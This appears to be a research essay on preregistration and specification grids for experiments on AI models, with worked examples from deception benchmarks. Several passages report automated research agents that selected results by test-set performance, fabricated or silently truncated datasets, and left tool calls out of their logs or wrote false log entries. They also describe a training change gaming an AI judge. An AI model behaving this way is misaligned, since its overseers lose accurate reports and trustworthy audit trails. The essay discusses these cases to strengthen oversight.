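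The BBQ figure is more troubling, because the February post's discussion of answer formats opened with it. The gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores was 16.2 points in February but 4.8 in October, and the paper gives no reason for the change. The multiple-choice scores for the other four tests in that comparison stayed the same.

No grid built from the stored responses would have revealed that the wrong Gemini model had answered. Excluding Gemini would have shown that the sycophancy average depended heavily on it, but the same would have happened if the right model were unusually sycophantic. Comparing the name of the model that answered each request, which was in the logs, with the name of the model requested would have exposed the error. That check takes a few lines of code, and a lab should run it before building a grid.

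Gringras also withdrew the February post's conclusion that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". He had based it on a comparison in which map-reduce made no difference when the answer format stayed the same. But every intermediate call in that comparison received the whole question, so the scaffold was different from the one that had caused the drop. In the October version, Gringras treats the comparison as uninformative about the original scaffold.

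### Two grids of prompts

The grids in Gringras's study mostly reanalyse one set of outputs, whereas Vaccaro generated new outputs for nearly every specification. Vaccaro's demonstration tested whether language models show *anchoring*, the tendency of people to give higher estimates of a quantity after seeing an arbitrary high number. The grid crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications.

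Each specification gave an anchoring index, which is 0 if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0 to above 1. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could select three models from different companies, report consistent human-like anchoring in all three, and present this as a robustness check. This supports the case for registering such experiments in advance.

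It is less informative about anchoring. Only the outlier rule concerns how to analyse an existing set of answers. The other choices define 1,215 different experiments, each on one model and one question. An anchor may well affect answers to some questions more than others, and a distant anchor may have a different effect from a close one. Much of the spread could therefore be real variation in the effect, which an experimenter would want to measure by averaging over questions and reporting each model separately. Few researchers would publish a specification based on a single question, either.

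In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh study the use of language models as substitutes for survey respondents. Their grid has 2,592 cells across six models and varies the persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of worked examples. They apply 600 specifications to three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and look at the gap between the answers models give as supporters of each party.

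The gap had the expected direction in 95% of specifications for two of the questions and 83% for the third. A permutation test put the threshold for a real signal at about 49%. The most influential choice depended on the topic. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16.0% of the variance and the choice of model 6.5%, while on the other two questions the choice of model mattered most. A pilot on one topic may therefore not show which choices are safe to hold fixed on another.

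Crainic and colleagues also compared the models with real voters, which few grids allow. On the well-formed questions, the gap between the parties was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large in the models' answers as in the survey. A researcher with no human data could have found a gap in the same direction in nearly every specification and wrongly concluded that the models were good substitutes for voters.

### When every specification uses the same poor measure

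The estimate from specification *k* can be written as

*b*ₖ = θ + δ + *e*ₖ

where θ is the effect on the property of interest, δ is the effect on anything else that the benchmark picks up, and *e*ₖ is what the particular specification adds. Comparing two specifications gives *b*₁ − *b*₂ = *e*₁ − *e*₂, and both θ and δ disappear. A specification curve shows how much the *e*ₖ vary. It contains no information about δ, however many specifications it has, unless some of them use a different measure.

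In the earlier case, the AI judge and the human raters both mistake ignorance for deception. Suppose they mark 300 of the old model's 1,000 answers as deceptive and 246 of the new model's, a reduction of 5.4 points, but 100 of the 300 and 46 of the 246 were honest mistakes. Each model then deceived its user 200 times. The training taught the new model some facts but didn't change how often it deceived users, so θ is 0 and δ accounts for all 5.4 points. Changing the scorer, the refusal rule or the set of questions won't reveal the error.

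The lab can investigate by asking both models the same questions without giving them a reason to mislead, and keeping only the questions that both answer correctly. A false answer to one of these questions under pressure is much more likely to be deception. If the reduction disappears on these questions, the original benchmark was probably measuring knowledge. This requires new outputs, but the lab would learn more from them than from running another hundred specifications on the old ones.

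The map-reduce result has a similar ambiguity. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and in a sample of map-reduce calls that Gringras traced, the answer options reached only 8 of 423 intermediate calls. The scaffold had therefore changed the test as well as the way the model worked. All 18 specifications agreed because they used the same tests. Gringras then added the options back to every intermediate call for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items. This recovered 91% of the lost safety for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. For some models, then, much of the drop may come from the multiple-choice format, and users who ask open-ended questions might not experience it.

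Open-ended questions aren't automatically a better measure than multiple-choice ones. On 70 sycophancy items, models gave independent answers 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. GPT-5.2 was the most independent model on the multiple-choice version, and Opus was on the open-ended version. But a script scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so the comparison changed both the format and the scorer. Having the judge score both versions would separate the two effects.

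A poor measure does more damage when someone uses it to select results. Suppose the lab uses an automated researcher, an AI system that designs, runs and analyses experiments. It tries 40 training changes, tests each new model on 1,000 questions, and reports the change that reduces deception most. If none of the changes works, the best of the new models will still look about 3 points better than the old model on average, by chance. Most specifications will also show an improvement, because they use the same answers that made that model look best. A joint test on the selected model would correct for this only if every shuffle repeated the selection from all 40.

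Testing the winner on fresh questions removes any advantage it gained by luck, but not one it gained by exploiting the benchmark, for example through a training change that teaches the model to add phrases the judge scores as honest. To catch that, the lab needs a held-out benchmark with a different kind of question and a different scorer, which the automated researcher has never been able to test against. Running the automated researcher again from the start is a weaker check because, if its copies share habits as strongly as the AI analysts in the finance pilot did, several of them may find the same flaw in the benchmark and report it as the same discovery.

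Gringras chose bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal partly because they have established benchmarks, most of which a script can score against an answer key. Researchers who study scheming or deception often have neither an answer key nor a second benchmark they trust. The study did not test whether scores on scheming or deception evaluations depend on the answer format or the scaffold.

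## Whether running everything protects better than preregistration

A lab that wants others to trust its result can commit to one analysis before it has any data, or it can run and report every analysis it could defend. Each approach addresses problems that the other misses. The table compares a lab that preregisters a single specification with one that reports a full grid of specifications but preregisters nothing.

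| Threat | Preregistering one analysis | Reporting the full grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking a result after seeing it | Prevents it if the plan is complete and really came first | Prevents it if the author didn't pick the grid after seeing the results |
| Hiding failed experiments | Leaves a record of them if the lab registers each one publicly | No protection |
| An arbitrary single analysis | No protection | Shows how much the result depends on it |
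| An unlisted choice | The author can still make it after seeing the data | Every specification uses the same option |
| A coding error | Little protection | Reveals it only if some specifications avoid the faulty code |
| A poor measure | Little protection | Reveals it only if some specifications use a different measure |

Coding errors and poor measures can go undetected even when a study uses both approaches. Gringras had a preregistered plan and a specification curve but still collected 2,000 responses from the wrong Gemini model. A lab can follow its plan exactly and still run a faulty script, and running every specification may repeat the error hundreds of times.

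Neither preregistration nor a multiverse analysis can cover choices that researchers haven't noticed. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* describes a study that followed researchers through a preregistered clinical trial in the Netherlands. The researchers made some decisions without considering alternatives, so they could not have put those decisions in the plan and would have left them out of a multiverse grid too. With either approach, a lab's best protection is to share its code so that others can find the choices it missed.

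A registry helps expose hidden failures by leaving evidence of what researchers planned. In one study that Maziarz cites, reports of about half of the preregistered psychology experiments omitted some of the planned hypotheses. In another sample, only one of 27 studies disclosed every deviation from its plan. These are poor results for preregistration, but critics could count the missing hypotheses only because the plans existed, whereas a specification curve contains no trace of an experiment its author left out.

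### The argument from cheap experiments

A registered analysis is still just one of those in the grid, and the author may have had no strong reason to choose it. A timestamp proves that the plan existed on a certain day, but readers can't verify what the author had seen by then, or whether anyone had already run the experiment. Readers can check a grid more directly by rerunning it.

Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, went further and doubted that preregistration would work at all for experiments on AI models. The paper used GPT-3 in place of human subjects in economics experiments. Horton argued that registries work because experiments have a fixed cost, and that the benefit is hard to see when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". A researcher could try 100 versions for $100 in 50 minutes, then register the one that worked. Horton preferred a norm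 of "push button" reproducibility, where anyone can copy the code, rerun the experiment and see whether slightly different wording changes the result.

The February 2026 revision, by Horton, Filippas and Manning, no longer has this passage in its conclusion, but it still relies on openness. To prevent "prompt hacking", it recommends publishing all the code and reporting results under many versions of the prompt. In one experiment, models with different political personas judged whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Horton and colleagues repeated the experiment in ten languages and with ten rewritten scenarios. They also asked GPT-4 for ten scenarios meant to change the answer, and report that the main pattern held throughout. Looking for versions that might break a result is a more demanding test than rewording the prompt at random, but the author still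 decides which versions to publish.

### Why low cost might make commitment more important

In a position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Vaccaro answers Horton directly, arguing that low cost makes preregistration more necessary. Expense used to limit how many options a researcher could try, and Vaccaro argues that preregistration provides the restraint that expense no longer does. Experiments on people offer many analytic choices, but recruiting and paying participants makes it hard to try them all. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave fewer choices. Experiments on AI agents are cheap and leave most choices open.

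Vaccaro compares this with meta-analysis, which combines the results of existing studies. Reanalysing published studies takes very few resources, yet researchers widely support registering meta-analyses in advance, because the author can choose which studies and outcomes to include. The comparison shows that people can accept a registry for research that takes few resources, but not that the registry stops authors from looking at the studies before they register.

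Horton and Vaccaro agree that researchers can now search easily, but they disagree about whether a registry entry makes searching harder. Filing an entry after a search takes only a few minutes, so Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Readers should know if a researcher tried 15 prompts before registering one, even though the researcher may have done nothing wrong.

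Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie on the form, but replies that a written record makes deception riskier and easier to detect. The disclosure should work better on honest researchers, who Gelman and Loken argued cause much of the problem. Someone who would never invent data may forget a dozen abandoned prompts unless required to report them on a form.

Publishing the code would not replace this disclosure. As Vaccaro points out, open code lets readers reproduce the final experiment but doesn't include the prompts, models and settings that the author tried and dropped. It also leaves reviewers to find fragile results, though they have little time and would have to pay for the model calls. Agents have since made that work much cheaper, but they can't recover the abandoned prompts from the final script.

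Researchers sometimes object that registration would discourage unexpected discoveries, or that it suits only significance tests. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore if they label the results exploratory, and can register an estimand or an accuracy metric as easily as a p-value.

The evidence that preregistration works is encouraging but mixed. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered research reported smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if preregistration reduced p-hacking. But careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, which would produce the same pattern. Maziarz describes a comparison of field experiments in economics, which concluded that sufficiently detailed analysis plans can reduce p-hacking. However, a review of 300 psychology papers found that the plans often lacked methodological details and that undisclosed deviations were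 frequent. None of these studies compared preregistration with reporting a full grid.

### Choosing among 243 grids

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, argue that robustness checks are inadequate protection against p-hacking because the choice of which checks to run and report is "itself an unconstrained degree of freedom". An author could search for a grid of analyses that looks robust, just as others search for a significant p-value. They propose instead that researchers register a plan before a model is released, then test it on that model.

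Even a small experiment gives the author many grids to choose from. Suppose it has five analytic choices with two options each. For each choice, the author can include both options in the grid, only the first, or only the second, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible grids. Of these, 32 contain just one specification.

Suppose also that the training change appears to reduce deception significantly only when half-truths count as deceptive and an AI judge scores the answers. The other three choices make no difference. Eight of the 32 specifications are then significant, and an author who has seen all 32 can choose which of the grids below to report.

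| Choices left open | Specifications in each grid | Possible grids | Grids with only significant results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 80 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 80 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

The author can report that the effect was significant in all eight specifications, however the lab made the other three choices. That would be true, but the effect was significant in only 25% of the full grid. A hostile critic could use the same freedom to include only the specifications scored by human raters and report that none of the 16 was significant.

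The false-positive rate depends on whether the open choices affect the results. Suppose the training has no effect. The choice of scorer and the rule for half-truths give four combinations, whose results we assume are independent for simplicity. If the other three choices barely affect the results, each combination has eight near-identical specifications. The chance that at least one combination is significant is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, and whenever that happens the author has eight agreeing results to report, so eight hand-picked specifications would be no better than one.

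Applying the joint test only to the eight chosen specifications doesn't fix this, because each shuffle would also have to repeat the author's search for them.

The objection is much weaker when the options produce substantially different results. If all 32 specifications were independent, an author could still find a single significant result about 81% of the time, but the chance of finding a grid of four or more specifications that were all significant would be at most 80 × 0.05⁴, or 1 in 2,000. In real grids, the specifications are neither identical nor fully independent. A reader can get some idea of how much they differ by checking how many answers each option drops or reclassifies.

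Authors seem to leave out many of the checks that could weaken their claims. In the study of 324 finance papers, Gao and Xiao had an agent identify the four to six choices that most threatened each paper's claim. The papers did not discuss 42% of these choices. Some authors may have run the checks and hidden the results, and others may not have thought of them. Gao and Xiao warn that if referees expect every result to survive every check, authors may report only the checks that pass.

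A real paper also allows far more than 243 grids. With 26 choices, the median in that study, there are 230,230 ways to pick the six that a typical grid varied. Gao and Xiao's agents picked which choices to vary before estimating any alternatives. An author who reports a grid without a record of when they chose it can't show that they did the same.

### Readers who build their own grid

Hand-picking a grid is riskier for an author if readers can rebuild the full one. In the deception example, a reader who added human raters to the author's eight specifications would find results that were not significant. With a paper's replication package, Gao and Xiao's agents could build and run a new grid for about $56. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that AI-made multiverses could also help authors p-hack by giving them more outcomes to choose from. But readers with the same data could generate those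 outcomes cheaply too.

Reading a paper is not enough to tell how its analysis was chosen. Miao and colleagues asked reviewers to look for major errors in analyses by AI agents that had been given a starting belief, which the human reviewers didn't know about. Reviewers saw a summary of each reported analysis but not the other 99 specifications the agent had tried. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 analyses. Human experts checked 40 and, by majority, passed 31.

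Miao and colleagues therefore propose an *m-value*, the probability that another plausible analysis would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having AI agents generate many plausible analyses of the same data. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses were among the most extreme 5% by this measure, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the researchers had picked at random from the same set of analyses. The excess could mean that researchers favoured extreme results, or that they use methods agents rarely choose. The finance pilot gives some reason to suspect the second explanation.

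A reader needs the data to do any of this. Gao and Xiao had 620 candidate papers for their finance study, including those they added through citations, but lacked the necessary data for 228 of them (37%).

For an experiment on an AI model, the lab would need to share every prompt, every raw output and the code that scored them. Readers could then change the scorer or the refusal rule, but to test a different prompt they would need access to the model, which may not last. Horton noted in a 2023 draft that companies have no obligation to keep a model available, and the GPT-3 models in that draft have since been withdrawn. Many alignment experiments use internal models that outsiders could never run.

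Sharing all of an experiment's outputs doesn't protect readers if the lab ran other experiments and never reported them. Suppose a lab tries 20 unrelated training changes, none of which works. The chance that at least one gives a significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the lab publishes only that experiment, with all its outputs, a reader who rebuilds the grid will use the same answers that favored the change by chance, and can't add the other 19 experiments without knowing that they exist.

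If the lab had publicly registered all 20, a reader would see 20 plans and one paper. The lab could also register only the winning change and test it again on new questions, with about a 5% chance of another significant result. A full grid tells readers more than a registered analysis does about a single experiment with shared outputs, but when a lab runs hundreds of experiments and publishes a few, a record of every experiment matters more than a larger grid for the published ones.

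### What automation does to a registered plan

Agents can fix some of the weaknesses of preregistration. Maziarz quotes a description of an ideal plan that covers every step, allows only one interpretation of each, and rules out any additional steps. Few researchers write plans like that, because it takes a lot of work. An agent can write the whole analysis as a script, from the raw answers to the verdict, and test it on simulated data before the lab registers it. Any later change would then appear in the code, so undisclosed deviations would be easy to find.

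But an agent can also run the whole experiment before anyone registers the plan. Thomas and colleagues point out that preregistration protects against p-hacking only because the data don't exist yet, whereas a released model is always available. At one cent each, 2,000 answers cost $20. The lab could collect them, adjust the plan until it gives a good result, register the plan, and collect the answers again. It could then truthfully say that it collected all the paper's data after registering.

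Asking the same model the same questions again may not provide new evidence. In a study of people, a second sample means different people. At a temperature of zero, where the model picks the most likely word each time, the lab will get nearly the same answers, so any luck in the first run will carry over to the second. The lab needs new questions, chosen by a rule that it can't adjust after seeing the answers. Even then, the result may depend on a prompt that happens to suit that one model.

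Agents also make it easy to register many plans and publish only the one that works. Thomas and colleagues note that the AsPredicted registry flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, while the OSF registry makes registrations public after an embargo. An agent could probably reword a plan enough to avoid the duplicate check. Making every plan public is a stronger defence if somebody looks for the plans that never led to a paper.

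### Registering the option most likely to succeed

Maziarz argues that even if every preregistered plan were complete and every researcher followed it, the field would still fill up with well-conducted studies that contradict one another. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and small decisions about design and analysis can change a result. Researchers therefore have a reason to register whichever defensible version seems most likely to give them something new. Maziarz calls this practice "pre-hacking".

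For example, the sponsor of a drug trial can register a design that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit. It can also compare the drug with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that mimics the drug's side effects. Patients who notice side effects may then guess that they have the real drug and report feeling better, which makes the drug look more effective.

Choosing a registered design in this way isn't always misuse. A trial in the patients most likely to benefit is reasonable if the paper limits its conclusion to them, but becomes misuse if the conclusion is broader than the estimand. Maziarz gives evidence for the incentives and for the fragility of results, but doesn't measure how often researchers choose registered designs this way.

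An AI lab could easily preregister a favorable analysis, because it can learn from earlier models which options help. In the first deception experiment, the deception rate fell when refusals counted as non-deceptive but rose when the lab dropped them. Suppose the lab saw this pattern in an earlier model and, for the next model, registers the rule that counts refusals as non-deceptive, writes new questions and follows the plan exactly. The rate falls again. The p-value is valid and the timestamp is genuine, but a reader who learns only that deception fell will not know that the new model misleads people more often when it answers.

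Reporting both rules in separate grids would reveal this. A grid protects against this kind of selection better than a perfect plan for one analysis does. Maziarz also lists multiverse methods as a possible alternative to relying on preregistration.

Researchers can also choose a favourable design, and a grid of reanalyses doesn't address that choice. Maziarz cites a study that pooled 19 earlier projects and found that differences in design caused about as much variation in results as differences in analysis. Trying another design requires new data. In a drug trial, that could mean recruiting hundreds more patients for a second placebo group, whereas the lab could collect 2,000 more answers to a differently worded prompt for about $20.

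## Fixing the set of specifications in advance

A lab that registers its whole grid before collecting data can't pick a flattering specification or grid afterwards, and readers still see how much the result depends on the analysis. According to Short and colleagues, a common misconception is that a multiverse analysis makes preregistration unnecessary. Researchers have few templates for registering a grid, although Short and several co-authors have released a tool called SMART that records which options a researcher considered and why they kept or rejected each one.

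### From pilot to verdict

For an experiment on an AI model, the combined procedure has seven steps.

1. Pilot on questions or models that the real experiment will not use, and log every run.
2. State the estimand.
3. List the analytic choices and check each option on the pilot data.
4. Register the grid, the summary statistic, the joint test and the rule for the verdict, together with the code.
5. Produce new data.
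6. Run every specification with the registered script.
7. Report every specification and every departure from the plan.

The lab can change the design after the pilot if it decides beforehand which results will lead to which changes. In Vaccaro's example, the difficulty of a task is unknown, so the researcher registers that if pilot accuracy is below 20%, the model will get 500 more tokens of context, and that if it is above 90%, harder items will come from a backup set.

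Checking the options includes reading the test items. Gringras registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, later realised that they were factual questions about AI models, such as whether a model uses self-attention, and had to find a replacement. Reading a few dozen items during the pilot would probably have exposed the problem.

The plan has to be exact. Vaccaro's template calls for the model version, the prompts word for word, the limits on tokens and retries, the version and prompt of any AI judge, and the rule for refused or malformed answers. A researcher who wants to compare several prompts or models must list them all in the plan and report the results for each in the paper.

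The plan also needs a rule for combining the results, such as the median of the specification curve, a pooled estimate or the worst case. The median suits a question about the typical size of an effect, because one poor option can't move it far. The worst case suits a claim such as "this monitor catches sabotage", because an adversary might find the conditions in which the monitor fails.

The verdict rule should cover results the lab would dislike. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a study of changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, had a dated plan for every paid experiment, and the plans set out the null and unfavourable outcomes before there were any results. Two of the reported verdicts came from branches the researchers would have preferred not to trigger.

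Some safety research can't go on a public registry. The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* warns that researchers should not have to publish dangerous results because they registered the experiment, and that even an unexplained failure to publish could reveal something about them. A lab can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short string that would no longer match if anyone edited the file, and show the file to an auditor. The lab should number the hashes and show the auditor every plan, so that it can't reveal only the one that worked.

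Departures from a plan do less damage when readers know about them. Gringras published a log of changes, which included using a different statistical model and adding a sixth AI model. The registered plan for the follow-up experiment on review instructions called for new questions, but all 600 came from the main study. Because Gringras disclosed this, readers can treat the follow-up as exploratory.

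### Where new data can come from

New questions are usually the easiest source. The lab can register a large pool of them and draw the sample using a public random number that hasn't been generated yet, such as the following week's lottery result. It then can't try several samples and keep the best, as long as it hasn't already run the models on the whole pool.

Someone else can also write and keep the questions. The lab hands over its models and script, and that person runs them. This works well once, but if the lab sees the result, adjusts its method and asks for another test on the same questions, it starts to fit the method to those questions.

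In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how quickly this happens. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 random attributes each, gave every case a random label, and split the cases into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It labeled more than 63% of the holdout cases correctly, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new cases.

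Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst submits a quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm calculates it in both sets.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added, the algorithm returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
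3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04, this prevented the false result in the simulation. But by the paper's formula, a mathematical guarantee of answering 40 questions to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of five, would take about 25 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the formula's constants for direct use, and their own simulation used looser settings than the proof requires.

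A lab with 1,000 held-out questions would do better with the stricter rule proposed in *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018), under which the keeper answers only "pass" or "fail", with no p-value or effect size. Suppose an automated researcher submits up to 40 training changes in turn and stops at the first pass. Every answer before that is "fail", so the researcher could have written the whole list before the first test by assuming that each change would fail. An ordinary correction for 40 tests is therefore enough. Each change passes only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 40, or 0.00125, and the chance that any useless change passes is at most 5%. If the keeper also reported how close each change came to passing, the researcher could use the near misses to choose the next one, and this argument would no longer hold.

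Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that a journal could act as keeper of the held-out set. For a multiverse analysis, the keeper would run the registered grid and return only the verdict. It has to run the models itself, because a researcher who saw the held-out questions could train on them. The lab needs a second held-out set to estimate the size of the winning effect, because the set used to select the winner will tend to exaggerate it.

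### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem of secret trial runs by using a future model. The researcher finalises the prompts and analysis on current models and registers them, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The researcher then runs the registered analysis on the first eligible model to be released.

A stranger should be able to tell from the rule whether a new model qualifies. It can set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score or a maximum share of unusable answers, and it should specify what happens if a company launches a new family of models or the first eligible model can't do the task.

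Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the team assumed that none were written by AI and counted a result as false if a model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs, so a result counted as false if a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

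Researchers ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The configurations varied the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model received one item or ten at a time. Some prompts hinted at the answer that a dishonest researcher would want.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False results | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
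| 95% confidence interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |
| False results as a share of all valid results | 12% | 24% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of the seven combinations of task and configuration that had given a false result on the previous model, six did not on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for this proportion runs from about 49% to 97%.

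The protection remained when the simulated researcher chose configurations more strategically. When the researcher registered the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that had most often produced false results, at least 60% still failed to carry over. With models from a single company, the figure was at least 50%, though some companies had few cases. When Thomas and colleagues planted real effects in the diary data, the next model detected them again about as often as the same model did on resampled data.

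The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days and the mean was 14.5, although one gap over the winter lasted seven weeks. Waiting without registering would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the registration gave a false result under at least one configuration, and a researcher free to search the configurations could have found it.

The last row of the table, calculated from the published results, helps explain what the protocol achieved. In the diary task, 24% of all results were false, and when one model gave a false result, the next model also gave one 27% of the time. Searching on the old model therefore gave a researcher almost no advantage on the new one. For the reviews, the corresponding rates were 12% and 26%, so part of the bias persisted.

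The diary threshold was also lenient. A result on 100 pairs would need to reach 59% to be significant in a one-sided test, and only two of the 44 false results did. Many of the others may have been noise, which a new set of diaries would also have shown. Both tasks had only two possible answers, so the results may not apply to open-ended ones.

The model was a measuring instrument in these tasks. A safety lab can use the protocol the same way by registering a plan to use the first eligible model released afterward to judge the answers. The models under test stay the same, but the lab can't tune its scoring prompt to the judge.

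The protocol is less useful when the model is the subject of the experiment, because a claim about one model cannot be confirmed on its successor. If a training method reduces deception in model A but not in model B, the first result may have been false, or it may have been true only of A. A company deciding whether to release A needs to test A on new questions. A developer may also have access to its own models months before release, so the eligible set should contain only models that the developer can't access early.

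### A filled-in plan

The following hypothetical plan tests whether adding examples of honest answers to a model's fine-tuning data makes the model mislead users less often. The claim is about the training method, so the lab repeats the training.

| Item | Registered entry |
| --- | --- |
| Estimand | Average reduction, in percentage points, in the share of questions on which the fine-tuned model misleads the user |
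| Questions | Each gives a reason to mislead, and the model before fine-tuning answers it correctly when that reason is absent |
| Training | Eight pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair share a random seed, and only one gets the honesty examples |
| Pilot | Four other pairs, 300 other questions and nine prompt wordings, with the full log attached |
| New data | 1,000 questions from a locked pool of 20,000, drawn with a public random number published after registration |
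| Scorer | AI judge from company X, or from company Y |
| Half-truths | Deceptive, or honest |
| Refusals | Strict or broad definition, always counted as not deceptive |
| Ambiguous questions | Keep, or drop |
| Prompt | Three wordings |
| Grid | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 specifications |
| Summary | Median reduction across the 48 specifications |
| Joint test | Swap the labels within each pair in all 2⁸ = 256 ways, rerun the grid each time, and count the medians at least as large as the real one |
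| Unusable answers | Retry once, then drop. Stop if more than 2% fail in any run |
| Second grid | The same 48 specifications with refusals dropped, reported separately and not used for the verdict |

The 16 models each answer 1,000 questions under three wordings, which makes 48,000 answers. At one cent each, they cost $480, excluding scoring. The lab checks the conditions below in order and stops at the first that applies.

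| Verdict | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| The method reduces deception | The median reduction is at least 3 points, the joint p-value is at most 0.05 (12 or fewer of the 256 medians), and the median is at least 1 point for each of the 11 options |
| The method increases deception | The same conditions with the signs reversed |
| No useful reduction | The data rule out a reduction of 3 points at the 5% level |
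| Inconclusive | Anything else |

For the third verdict, the script subtracts 3 points from every pair's reduction and swaps the labels again. If 12 or fewer of the 256 medians are as low as the one from the real labels, a true reduction of 3 points is unlikely.

The lab should work out in advance how often the plan would lead to each verdict. Suppose the reductions in the pilot pairs had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With eight pairs, the standard error is about 1.2 points. A true reduction of 5 points would lead to the first verdict roughly 90% of the time, and one of 3 points slightly less than half the time. If the method did nothing, the result would be inconclusive about 30% of the time. If the lab finds this rate too high, it can add pairs before registering. Adding questions or specifications would help much less.

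Suppose the median reduction is 3.9 points and nine of the 256 medians are at least as large, for a p-value of 0.035. But in the 24 specifications that use judge Y, the median is only 0.6 points. The verdict is inconclusive because the effect depends on which judge scores the answers. Without the registered rule, the lab might then have decided that judge Y was unreliable and dropped it. The lab can still investigate by asking human raters to score the answers on which the judges disagree, then register a new experiment with the better judge.

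### When the researcher is an AI agent

An automated researcher may select results without being told to. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to paper. Both chose which experiments to report using scores that included test-set performance, and they favoured experiments that did well on the test set even when the validation results were weak. They also sometimes made up datasets or used only part of the data they were given, and did not mention this in the papers they wrote.

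An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers classified them as flawed or sound with 51% accuracy. Its accuracy rose to 74% with the logs and code, so Luo and colleagues want journals to require both.

The agent's own log is not enough, though, because the software that connects a model to its tools usually writes the log too. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 such frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software. They made one framework write false entries into a hash-chained log as it ran. The hashes verified in all 28 runs, because a hash shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it. Another framework, used as released, left some of the model's tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs.

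Dai and colleagues address this by having a separate process keep a second log of every message to and from the model, every program the agent starts and every file it changes. A public service timestamps the entries. In a test with all the rules fixed beforehand, comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 planted alterations. The check for added or altered entries raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In a similar test, an AI reader with only the ordinary log detected about half of the alterations.

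Someone who controls the second log could still rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked theirs against the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and the records matched exactly. A lab that experiments on its own internal models is also the provider, so an outside party should receive a hash of the second log every day.

Access controls should prevent the agent that fixes the grid from seeing the results. It can read the pilot data, but its account should not be able to open the new questions or send them to the models under test. A different process collects the answers after registration, and the registered script calculates the verdict. After that, an agent that helps write the paper can see everything, because it can no longer change the grid or the rule. Gao and Xiao's pipeline let the code reviewer see results, which is the kind of access that permissions should block.

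The registration timestamp has to come from an outside registry or timestamping service, because the agent can set a computer's clock or rewrite a code repository's history. The registered file should include hashes of the code and the question pool. A reviewer can then compare the registration time with the provider's record of the first call that used one of the new questions. A plan that relies on an unreleased model is easier to check because the release date is public.

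### A reviewer's checklist

- Does the plan state one estimand, and does every specification in the grid estimate it?
- Did an outside service date the plan before the first call that used the new data?
- Does the pilot log list every prompt, model and setting that the researchers tried?
- Are the questions new, and could the researchers have run them before registering?
- Does the number of reported specifications match the number in the registered grid?
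- Did the plan fix the summary statistic, the joint test and the meaning of "inconclusive"?
- Does the registered code, run on the raw outputs, give the reported verdict?
- Do the authors list every departure from the plan and show the result without it?
- What happened to the lab's other registered experiments on the same question?
- If an agent did the work, who else holds a copy of its log, and could the agent that fixed the grid see the results?
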